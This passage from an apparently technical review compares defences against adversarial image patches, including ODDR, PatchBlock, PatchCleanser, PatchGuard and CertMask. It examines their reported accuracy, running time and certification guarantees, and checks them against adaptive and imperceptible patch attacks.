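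This difference may understate what PatchBlock achieved, but probably not by much, because robust accuracy in *Anomaly Unveiled* hardly fell as the attacks grew stronger. The 50-pixel GAP patches in that paper cut ResNet-50's accuracy to 4.5%, close to where PatchBlock started. The DBSCAN defence raised accuracy to 67.4% against those patches, and ODDR raised it to 77.8%.

PatchBlock's lead also depends on which of its results the table uses. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested it on three devices, with a new random sample of images for each. Robust accuracy for ResNet-50 was 68.65%, 67.95% and 66.0%, and the table uses the highest. The average is 67.5%, which is 0.4 points above the result in *Anomaly Unveiled*, and the lowest result is below that paper's.

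The accuracy table omits ODDR, although the PatchBlock paper cites it and compares its running time. ODDR's 75.6% would be the highest accuracy in the table by 7 points. On these figures, PatchBlock is faster than ODDR but somewhat less accurate, which may be a sensible trade-off on a small device.

One other PatchBlock figure looks like a misprint. Against LaVAN, the vision transformer's robust accuracy was 73.1% on the laptop, 72.85% on one small computer and 83.2% on another. The paper says sampling causes differences of about 1% between devices, which would not explain a 10-point gap. The true value may be 73.2%.

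### Finding people

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested ODDR and PatchBlock on person detection, using a YOLO detector and AdvYOLO patches. They used outdoor photographs from INRIA and indoor scenes from the CASIA dataset. The papers label the last score below as AP and the other two as accuracy.

| Defence | Dataset | Clean, defence off | Undefended | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODDR | INRIA | 96.42% | 39.28% | 83.21% |
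| ODDR | CASIA | 96.77% | 32.25% | 93.54% |
| PatchBlock | INRIA | 100% | 14.28% | 92.86% |
| PatchBlock | CASIA | 100% | 17.07% | 100% |

The ODDR preprint reports its two robust scores inconsistently. Its table gives 83.21% for INRIA and 93.54% for CASIA, but one sentence swaps them. The sentence is almost certainly wrong, because the paper's list of contributions matches the table and a later comparison also gives 93.54% for CASIA. That comparison lists INRIA as 82.14% instead of 83.21%.

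The correct figure is probably 82.14%. The INRIA scores of 96.42%, 39.28% and 82.14% match 27, 11 and 23 out of 28, with the last digit sometimes cut off rather than rounded. No whole number out of 28 gives 83.21%. The CASIA scores match 30, 10 and 29 out of 31. PatchBlock's scores fit 14 or 28 cases for INRIA and 41 for CASIA.

If this reading is right, the detection results come from only a few dozen people or photographs. With 23 successes out of 28, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 92%. For 29 out of 31, it runs from about 79% to 98%. The intervals overlap, so ODDR may do no better indoors than outdoors. PatchBlock scored perfectly on CASIA, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%. The improvements are too large to be chance, but their exact size is uncertain. When ODDR was tested with the detector Faster R-CNN, the score rose from 33.33% to 86.66%,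 which is consistent with a sample of only 15 cases.

ODDR's published recovery rates seem to understate its results. Chattopadhyay and colleagues define the recovery rate as the number of outputs the defence corrects divided by the number of successful attacks. On CASIA, the attack hid about 20 people and ODDR recovered 19, which is 95%. The published rate is 61.29%, or 19 out of 31, so the denominator apparently included all the cases. On INRIA, recovering 12 out of 16 would be 75%, but the published rate is 43.86%.

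The scores for rival defences in the ODDR tests look even less reliable. On INRIA, Local Gradients Smoothing scored 21% and Jedi 28.03%, both below the detector's 39.28% with no defence. In the much larger benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, the same two defences raised the mean AP well above its undefended level. That benchmark covers more attacks and detectors, so the two sets of scores needn't match, but a drop below the undefended score suggests that the rival defences ran with unsuitable settings in the ODDR tests.

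Against naturalistic patches on CASIA, ODDR's AP was 87.5%, compared with 67% for Jedi and 50% for Local Gradients Smoothing. On INRIA the scores were 65%, 63% and 55% respectively, and Jedi had a higher recovery rate than ODDR. If the INRIA set again had about 28 cases, ODDR's 2-point lead over Jedi amounts to less than one case. The indoor CASIA scenes therefore give some support to the claim that naturalistic patches are outliers too, but the outdoor INRIA scenes give very little.

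### Estimating distance

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested ODDR on a model that estimates the distance of each pixel from a single photograph. The attack, SSAP, places a patch on an object in a street scene from the KITTI driving dataset and makes the model misjudge how far away the object is. The mean depth error is

E_d = Σ |d − d_adv| ⊙ M / Σ M

where d is the predicted depth on the clean image, d_adv is the prediction on the attacked image, and M holds 1 on the target object and 0 elsewhere. The model's own clean prediction serves as the truth, so an error of zero would mean that the defence had undone the attack completely, even if the model misjudged the distance to begin with.

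ODDR reduced this error from 0.59 to 0.11, and the share of the object's pixels that were off by more than 0.1 from 99% to 21%. These figures imply that the average error in the remaining 21% was between 0.15 and 0.52, so part of the object was still badly misplaced. A braking system might respond to that part, and the overall average would not reveal the problem. The paper doesn't report how many images the test used or how much ODDR distorts depth in a clean scene.

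### Running time

PatchBlock runs on a device's CPU while the model runs on its GPU. Chattopadhyay and colleagues timed both on a Lambda Tensorbook laptop and on two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Orin with 12 CPU cores and the Jetson Orin Nano with 6. The last column gives PatchBlock's time on the 416-pixel INRIA images used for person detection.

| Device | PatchBlock, 224-pixel image | ResNet-50 alone | PatchBlock, 416-pixel image |
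|---|---|---|---|
| Tensorbook | 74 ms | 18 ms | 326 ms |
| Jetson Orin | 204 ms | 61 ms | 782 ms |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 318 ms | 72 ms | 1,384 ms |

With ResNet-50, the defence takes 3.3 to 4.4 times as long as the model it protects. Across all three networks, the range is 2.1 to 5.5 times, a little wider than the two to four times the paper states.

Running the defence and the model in parallel hides only part of the added delay. The CPU can clean one image while the GPU classifies another, but the slower stage limits throughput. On the Orin Nano, ResNet-50 alone could process about 14 images a second, but the rate falls to about 3 when PatchBlock cleans one image at a time. Chattopadhyay and colleagues pass images through the defence in batches of two to four. Batching helps only if the CPU can clean a batch much faster than it could clean the same images one by one, which may be difficult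 because PatchBlock already uses parallel processing within each image. They report no speed for the combined system, so their claim that throughput is preserved remains untested.

Cleaning also delays the result for each image. On the Orin Nano, cleaning a 416-pixel image takes 1.4 seconds, during which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 19 metres. The PatchBlock paper calls this feasible for real-time use, which may be true for a doorway camera, but it is too slow for self-driving cars, which the paper also names as an application.

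The larger images take 3.8 to 4.5 times as long as the smaller ones. This is about what to expect if the time is proportional to the number of windows, which is 4.2 to 4.6 times as high for most strides.

PatchBlock spends most of its time computing mutual information. On the laptop, even the faster local version of that step takes about 60 of the 74 ms. Speeding up the isolation forest further could save only a few milliseconds.

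### Comparing speed with ODDR and Jedi

The PatchBlock paper reports that PatchBlock takes 0.317 seconds per image, ODDR 0.431 and Jedi 1.133. PatchBlock therefore takes about a quarter less time than ODDR and less than a third of Jedi's time. The paper doesn't name the device used for this comparison, but 0.317 seconds matches PatchBlock's time on the Orin Nano.

In the ODDR paper, however, Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that ODDR takes 0.034 seconds per image on an AMD Ryzen 5955 desktop processor. That is less than half of PatchBlock's time on the laptop, and nearly 13 times faster than the PatchBlock paper's figure for ODDR. Comparing the fastest time for each defence from its own paper would therefore make ODDR look quicker.

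Hardware probably explains a large part of the gap, because PatchBlock runs 4.3 times faster on the laptop than on the Orin Nano, and a desktop processor may be even faster. The number of trees, for which the ODDR paper gives two different values, may also contribute. The figures from a single device are a better guide for choosing between the two defences, provided both programs ran with the settings that produced their published accuracy.

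ODDR's time rises only from 0.034 seconds for classification to 0.041 seconds for person detection. If the detection images were also 416 pixels wide, ODDR would have to score more than three times as many windows as it does for classification. Either those images were smaller, or ODDR spends most of its time on steps that take the same time however many windows there are.

ODDR took 0.034 seconds, 1.8 times the 0.019 seconds that ResNet-50 took on a GPU in the same paper. *Anomaly Unveiled* gives no running time.

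Energy use follows the same order, at 15.83 joules per batch for PatchBlock, 20.57 for ODDR and 48.87 for Jedi. Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimated these figures from the power sensors in the Tensorbook, so the times and the energy probably come from different machines. With two to four images in a batch, PatchBlock would use about 4 to 8 joules per image. It uses 23% less energy than ODDR, but the measurements don't show how much either would use on the battery-powered devices PatchBlock is intended for.

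### Repeating the experiments

Chattopadhyay and colleagues say they can't release ODDR's code under an open licence because the project grant makes it proprietary. Other researchers would have to reimplement it, working out the number of trees and the meaning of the SVD percentage by trial and error. They would also need the tuned settings for each result, but the paper gives only ranges.

The other two papers also leave gaps. The DBSCAN settings printed in *Anomaly Unveiled* would flag every window of a 224-pixel image, and the PatchBlock paper gives neither the stride nor the number of trees. If an attempt to reproduce the reported accuracy fails, the defence may be weaker than reported, or the new program may differ from the original.

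The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues would be a good place to test new implementations, since its code and patched images are public. Its 11 defences include Jedi and Local Gradients Smoothing but not *Anomaly Unveiled*, ODDR or PatchBlock. Adding these three would give detection scores on thousands of images instead of a few dozen cases, with the same patches for every defence. The benchmark covers only detectors, so the classifier results would need a separate test, with settings chosen on one group of patches and accuracy measured on another.

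## Patches built to escape detection, and masking that needs no detection

Nearly all the results so far are for patches designed to fool the model, with no attempt to evade the defence. An adaptive attacker tries to beat both, and the obvious way to beat a window-based defence is to make the patch look ordinary. How much this helps the attacker depends on how much worse the patch becomes at fooling the model.

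### Matching the image's mean and spread

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on the idea behind their own DBSCAN defence in *Anomaly Unveiled*, and later on ODDR. They measured the mean and standard deviation of randomly chosen windows from the clean image, then kept the patch's own values close to these in each colour channel during training. The limits were fairly loose, since the patch's standard deviation could be up to 2.4 times that of the average window in the DBSCAN test and up to twice in the ODDR test.

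An ordinary patch produced two peaks in the plot of Mahalanobis distances. The constrained patch produced a single peak with a long tail, so its windows no longer formed a separate group. But the constrained patch was much weaker. The table compares it with an ordinary 38-pixel GAP patch on ResNet-50, whose accuracy without a patch is about 78%.

| Defence | Ordinary patch, defence off | Ordinary patch, defence on | Constrained patch, defence off | Constrained patch, defence on |
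|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Anomaly Unveiled* | 38.8% | 67.1% | 67% | Not reported |
| ODDR | 38.8% | 75.6% | 73% | 76% |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that a patch works because it contains information foreign to the rest of the image. Forcing the patch to resemble the image removes that information and most of the patch's effect, so on this view a patch cannot be both strong and hidden.

The table supports this argument for the attack they tested. If the DBSCAN defence missed every constrained patch, accuracy would still be about 67%, ignoring any harm from false alarms. Accuracy is almost the same when the defence tries to remove an ordinary patch, so the attacker would gain nothing by hiding the patch in this way. The ODDR figures lead to the same conclusion. The comparison is approximate because neither paper gives the size of the constrained patch.

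ODDR's 76% accuracy is hard to reconcile with the claim that the constrained patch is difficult to isolate. If the isolation forest had usually missed the patch, the later stages could hardly have raised accuracy from 73% to 76%. On a sample of 1,000 images, that rise is a net gain of 30 correct answers, whereas ODDR normally loses about 10 on clean images. The forest probably still flagged many of these patches. If so, the test used a weak patch, and a determined attacker would look for one that is harder to detect.

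### Why two statistics are a narrow test

The mean and standard deviation describe how bright the pixels are and how much they vary, but not how they are arranged. A smooth ramp from brightness 85 to 155 and a fine checkerboard of 100 and 140 both have a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of about 20. A detector that compares every pixel in a window may therefore still flag a patch that matches both numbers.

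The constraint may also rule out patches that the detector would have accepted. Because ODDR flags a fixed share of the windows, a patch escapes whenever enough other windows rank as more anomalous, even if it doesn't resemble the average window. In a photograph of a market or a forest, that could give the attacker many more patches to choose from. An attack that targets the ranking itself could therefore produce a stronger patch than one that targets two summary statistics.

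Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose these statistics because an isolation forest is not differentiable. Patch training normally relies on gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel affects the result. A forest only compares pixels with thresholds, so the attacker can't get a useful gradient from it. If a threshold is 120, raising a pixel from 118 to 119 has no effect, but raising it from 119 to 121 can send the window down another branch.

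This makes the attack harder to compute but does not rule it out. An attacker can train against a smooth approximation of the detector, or change the patch slightly and observe the result. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, used the second approach against five classifiers, starting with a patch made on a different model whose gradients they had. With at most 12,000 queries per image, they made the classifiers mislabel 89% to 97% of images. They did not attack an isolation forest, so the effort that would take is unknown.

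### Adaptive attacks in the detector benchmark

Zheng and colleagues designed attacks with full knowledge of each empirical defence in their benchmark and found that these attacks could substantially bypass many of the defences. This evidence is independent, but the benchmark does not include the DBSCAN defence, ODDR or PatchBlock.

PAD held up best among the defences that detect or segment patches, while SAC was easy to bypass. Zheng and colleagues say PAD resisted attack because its large segmentation model and use of semantic differences make it hard to compute gradients for an attack. Among the defences based on generative models, DIFFender was less affected than NutNet. DIFFender's diffusion model behaves randomly, so an attacker can't predict exactly how it will process a patch.

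In these cases the defence survived because the attack was difficult to optimise, and a better optimisation method might remove that protection. Zheng and colleagues cite Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's 2018 paper "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" for their definition of an adaptive attack. Isolation forests may be vulnerable in the same way. They also use random cuts, but averaging over 100 or 500 trees removes most of the randomness, so an attacker could probably predict the scores fairly well.

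Jedi and Zmask resisted for a different reason. According to Zheng and colleagues, effective patches generally have the high entropy and strong activations that these defenses detect, so an attacker who suppresses these features also weakens the attack. This agrees with the argument that making a patch stealthier makes it less effective.

An attacker could bypass Local Gradients Smoothing by making the patch smoother, because only some patches depend on sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. The method did much better than Jedi in the main benchmark, but the patches in that test were not designed to evade the defences. The main ranking is therefore less useful to an operator who expects attackers to know the defence.

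How much a patch is weakened by evading detection therefore depends on what the defence measures. Making the patch smooth seems to weaken it only a little, while lowering its entropy seems to weaken it more. The only direct evidence for an isolation forest that uses raw pixels is the ODDR test with two statistics per channel.

### A patch that people rarely notice

Dutta and Zhang designed IAP to be invisible to people. It changes an existing part of the image instead of replacing it with a separate picture. The attack favours places, such as detailed texture, where the model is sensitive to changes that people are unlikely to notice. It also penalises visible changes and preserves each pixel's base colour.

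IAP made ResNet-50 classify 99.5% of the images as "toaster". Within the patch area, its structural similarity to the original was 0.94, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.01 for GAP and LaVAN patches. Dutta and Zhang also showed pairs of clean and attacked images to 28 people with a background in machine learning. The participants identified the attacked image 4.2% of the time for IAP and 94.5% of the time for an attack that added bounded noise within a patch.

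The next table shows how often the attacker still got the label "toaster" after a defence processed the image. The bounded noise could change each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. Digital watermarking is Hayes's early defence, which uses saliency maps.

| Defence | GAP | LaVAN | Bounded noise | IAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | 46.8% | 50.9% | 68.2% | 78.6% |
| Jujutsu | 0.0% | 0.3% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
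| SAC | 2.7% | 3.8% | 11.6% | 100% |
| Digital watermarking | 1.4% | 54.0% | 79.0% | 89.8% |
| DIFFender | 35.5% | 53.2% | 95.7% | 99.8% |
| DiffPAD | 33.2% | 39.8% | 92.1% | 98.6% |

Jedi did best against IAP but stopped only about a fifth of the attacks. Jujutsu stopped every GAP patch but almost no IAP patches. Much of the evasion seems to come from keeping the changes small, since bounded noise also defeated DiffPAD and DIFFender in over 90% of cases. SAC was the exception, stopping most of the bounded noise but none of the IAP patches.

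These patches were not strictly adaptive, because Dutta and Zhang built them against ResNet-50 before applying any defence. An attacker who also targeted the defence might do better still. Their success shows that a patch need not be conspicuous to be strong. In 53.7% of the ResNet-50 images, the point that most influenced the classifier lay outside the patch, which helps explain why saliency-based defences fail.

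One advantage of the attack over the constrained patches in the ODDR tests may have been its larger patches. Each was 84 × 84 pixels, or 14% of the image, compared with 2.9% for a 38-pixel patch. A larger area lets the attacker spread the changes more thinly. On a Swin transformer with no defence, IAP succeeded on 99.4% of images at 14% coverage but on 72.2% at 2%, where the patch was also easier to see.

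The attacker also made a new patch for each image, which took about 19 seconds on a powerful GPU for that transformer. A sticker meant to work in many scenes can't match the colours and texture of every scene the way a patch made for one photograph can. Dutta and Zhang tested printed patches on five kinds of object and reported an average success rate of 70%, but those patches started from a picture of a sticker and only had to cause any wrong answer. The figure is also uncertain because it rests on five photographs per object.

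IAP was not run against the DBSCAN defence, ODDR or PatchBlock in these tests. It would probably be hard for them to detect, because the windows it alters stay close to the originals. ODDR might still flag the area if its texture already stood out against a plain background. Simplifying the area could then remove the fine changes, but might also damage the object.

### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

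Naturalistic patches are also designed to look harmless, but they are separate pictures placed in the scene. Zheng and colleagues say these patches are hard to find because their data distribution is unfamiliar, not because of their high-frequency detail.

That explanation matters less for a window-based detector, which only compares the picture with the rest of the scene. A dog printed on someone's chest may still look out of place in a street.

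PAD also compares regions with their surroundings, and its results give this idea some support. Zheng and colleagues compared six defences attack by attack, and PAD raised AP the most against both kinds of naturalistic patch, though its segmentation model may explain part of the gain.

ODDR did better against naturalistic patches indoors than outdoors. On the outdoor INRIA set, its AP against these patches was about 17 points lower than against AdvYOLO. Naturalistic patches are usually weaker attacks, so the lower score suggests that ODDR had more trouble removing them, although the gap may amount to only about five cases.

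The recovery rates also depend on the setting. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report 90.27% for ODDR and 76% for Jedi indoors, but 47% for ODDR and 51% for Jedi outdoors. A busy outdoor scene contains more unusual windows, which may make a realistic patch harder to single out, but the samples are too small to confirm this.

### Covering every possible location

PatchCleanser masks every place where the patch could be, so it does not need to detect the patch. Xiang and colleagues slide a mask over the image in fixed steps and run the classifier on each masked copy. They choose the positions so that at least one mask hides the whole patch, wherever it is and whatever it looks like.

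The spacing follows a simple rule. If the patch is p pixels wide and the masks start every s pixels, each mask must have a side of

p + s − 1

The earlier rule for fitting a window inside a patch applies here with the roles reversed, because the patch must now be guaranteed to fit inside the mask.

A 38-pixel patch can start at 224 − 38 + 1 = 187 different columns in a 224-pixel image. Six masks per axis must cover these starting columns, so the stride is 187/6, rounded up to 32. Each side of the mask is therefore 38 + 32 − 1 = 69 pixels. The masks start at columns 0, 32, 64, 96, 128 and 155, with the last one moved left to fit inside the image. The same positions apply to the rows, giving 36 masks.

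In the earlier example, the patch starts at column 100 and row 60. One mask covers columns 96 to 164 and rows 32 to 100, so it hides the whole patch. The other 35 masks leave at least part of it visible.

The defence still has to choose which copy's label to use. Suppose the photograph shows a banana and the patch makes the classifier output "toaster". The copy with the patch fully hidden gives "banana", but most of the others may give "toaster", and a simple majority vote would then produce the wrong label.

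PatchCleanser therefore uses two rounds:

1. It classifies all 36 copies with one mask each. If they agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each copy with a minority label and adds every other mask to it in turn. If the label never changes, it returns that label.
3. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

In the example, the "banana" copy contains no part of the patch, so the classifier should still output "banana" whichever second mask is added, even though each one hides a little more of the scene. If the attacker has made another copy produce "lamp", one of the second masks will hide the patch completely and should change the output back to "banana". The defence rejects "lamp" because of that change.

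### The proof and the 666 evaluations

Xiang and colleagues certify a labelled test image by running the classifier on the clean version under every possible pair of masks. If the classifier gives the right label every time, no patch that fits inside one of the masks can change PatchCleanser's answer.

Whatever patch the attacker adds, one mask hides it completely. With that mask in place, the attacked image is identical to the clean image with the same mask, so the classifier gives the right label, and it still does after any second mask. The right label therefore passes the second round if it is in the minority. A wrong minority label always fails, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right label. So when the right label is in the majority, every minority label fails and the defence returns the majority label.

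With 36 masks there are 36 × 35/2 = 630 pairs of different masks. We divide by 2 because masking A and then B produces the same image as masking B and then A. The check also includes the 36 images with a single mask, for a total of 666 evaluations. In general, n masks require n(n + 1)/2 evaluations.

An ordinary prediction often takes less computation, because the defence stops if the model gives the same answer for all 36 copies in the first round. If the answers differ, it may need up to 666 runs. At 17.9 ms per run, the speed of ResNet-50 on the laptop in the PatchBlock tests, 36 runs would take 0.64 seconds and 666 would take 11.9 seconds without batching. An attacker might therefore slow the system down even without changing its final answer.

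Using fewer masks saves time, but each one has to be larger. The table applies the spacing rule to a 38-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image.

| Masks per axis | Stride | Mask side | Share of the image under one mask | Runs in the first round | Runs for a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63 pixels | 100 pixels | 19.9% | 9 | 45 |
| 6 | 32 pixels | 69 pixels | 9.5% | 36 | 666 |
| 12 | 16 pixels | 53 pixels | 5.6% | 144 | 10,440 |

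Certificates fail mainly because the classifier must recognise the object with two masks on the image, which at six masks per axis can hide up to 19% of the image. PatchCleanser's certified robust accuracy on ImageNet is 62.1%, so the other 37.9% of test images have no proof of a right answer, though the defence may still classify many of them correctly under a particular attack.

The certificate also requires the true label and a clean copy of the image, which an operator doesn't have for a new photograph. Xiang and colleagues therefore treat certified robust accuracy as an estimate of how the system will perform in use, rather than a guarantee of a right answer for each new image.

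### When the mask hides the evidence

PatchCleanser can perform poorly on traffic signs. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied it to 2,000 German traffic-sign images from 43 classes, using 36 masks and patches that covered 2.4% of the image. The defence certified only 4.8% of the images with a normally trained ResNet-50, and 1.7% with a smaller network.

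The digits of a speed limit occupy a small area in the centre of the sign, so a single mask can hide them. For the smaller network, the error rate was about 3% with masks at the border and 50% to 59% with the four central masks. A single wrong prediction among the 666 prevents a certificate, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs was certified.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on images covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra weight on the centre. They left the defence unchanged, so the proof still applied. The table gives the results for both networks.

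| Network and training | Clean accuracy, defence on | Certified robust accuracy | Undefended accuracy, patched | Robust accuracy, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, with masks | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, normal | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, with masks | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

With normal training, PatchCleanser made both networks slightly less accurate on patched images, because they misclassified so many masked copies. Mask-aware training reversed this effect. It also improved the certificates substantially, but lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 2.4 points. In total, certification lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 5.5 points from the 99.2% it reached with normal training and no defence.

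The 85.7% comes from patches designed against the undefended network. Patches designed against the whole system could lower that figure, but not below 60.0% on these test images if they stay within the assumed size. The evidence is also limited because Saxena and colleagues trained each network once and used only digital patches. If two masks hide every digit, training can't recover the digits, so the network must rely on visible fragments or on other regularities in the dataset, which may not hold on a real road.

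### PatchGuard's window over features

PatchGuard slides its window over the network's internal features instead of the image. Each feature depends on only a small square of pixels, called its receptive field, so a patch can corrupt only a limited number of features. For example, with fields 17 pixels wide and starting every 8 pixels, a 38-pixel patch can affect at most 7 features along each axis.

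Each feature contributes evidence for each class. PatchGuard slides a window, as large as the largest area of features a patch can corrupt, over the evidence for a class. It removes the window with the highest total and adds up the rest. Suppose "toaster" has 5 units of evidence outside the patch and the attacker adds 55 inside it. PatchGuard removes the window containing the 55, leaving "toaster" with at most 5.

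Adding less evidence doesn't help the attacker. If the patch adds only 3 units, the defence removes a window worth at least 3, which again leaves "toaster" with at most 5. The attacker can still erase evidence for the true class under the patch, and the defence may remove another window of that evidence. A certificate requires the true class to win even after both losses.

This needs only one run of the network, but small receptive fields limit the context each feature can use. According to Xiang and colleagues, the best earlier certified defences reached only about 55% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80% to 90% for leading undefended models. PatchCleanser avoids this loss because it works with any classifier.

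Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare ODDR's robust accuracy of 79.1% with PatchGuard's 30.96%, but acknowledge that comparing the two types of defence is unfair. They also omit PatchCleanser, whose clean accuracy of 83.9% shows that a provable defence no longer has to lose so much accuracy on ordinary images.

### Proofs in a single round

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid the second round of masking. It places the masks so that six of them cover any possible patch. If the masked copies disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label. The paper reports certified robust accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the image, 13.4 points above PatchCleanser.

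Their rule, as described, seems to fail in one case. Suppose the six copies with the patch hidden give "banana" and nearly all the others give "toaster". If one more mask hides enough of the patch to disable it, "banana" appears seven times and the defence returns "toaster", the majority label. A certificate would have to rule out this case, so the 75.5% needs independent checking before anyone treats it as a firm lower bound.

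A single round doesn't always mean fewer runs either. Lyu and colleagues emphasise that the number of runs their method needs grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number. But their method needs many masks because it covers each location six times. For a 32-pixel patch and 48-pixel masks, their formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 runs for every image. With masks of the same size, PatchCleanser would need 144 runs when the copies agree and up to 10,440 when they don't. The single round therefore needs fewer runs in the worst case but may be slower on clean images.

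### What the guarantee assumes

A certificate holds only for patches that fit inside a mask. With masks designed for a 38-pixel patch, a 39-pixel patch that starts at column 31 extends one pixel beyond each of the two nearest masks. The proof then no longer applies, though the defence might still work. Preparing for a 50-pixel patch would require 79-pixel masks, six per axis, each covering 12.4% of the image.

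For an IAP patch of 84 pixels, each mask would have a side of 107 pixels and cover 22.8% of the image. Two masks could hide nearly half of the image, so few images would probably be certified. The patches that blend in best are much larger than those in PatchCleanser's main results. Certification is more practical for patches that cover 2% of the image, and at that size it protects against both visible and invisible patches.

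The computation needed grows quickly with the number of patches. To extend PatchCleanser's proof to two separate patches, the first round would have to use pairs of masks, and the second would add another pair. With the same 36 masks, a certificate would require 66,711 different masked images instead of 666. The classifier would also have to recognise objects with up to four masks in place.

Certified detectors face the same problem. Zheng and colleagues report that ObjectSeeker, which checks possible patch locations exhaustively, needs exponentially more computation as the number of patches increases. It scored well below PAD and NutNet in the benchmark, but that test used T-SEA patches, which were not designed to evade any of these defences. The test therefore measured the performance lost to ObjectSeeker's guarantee, but not the guarantee's benefit against attackers who know the defence.
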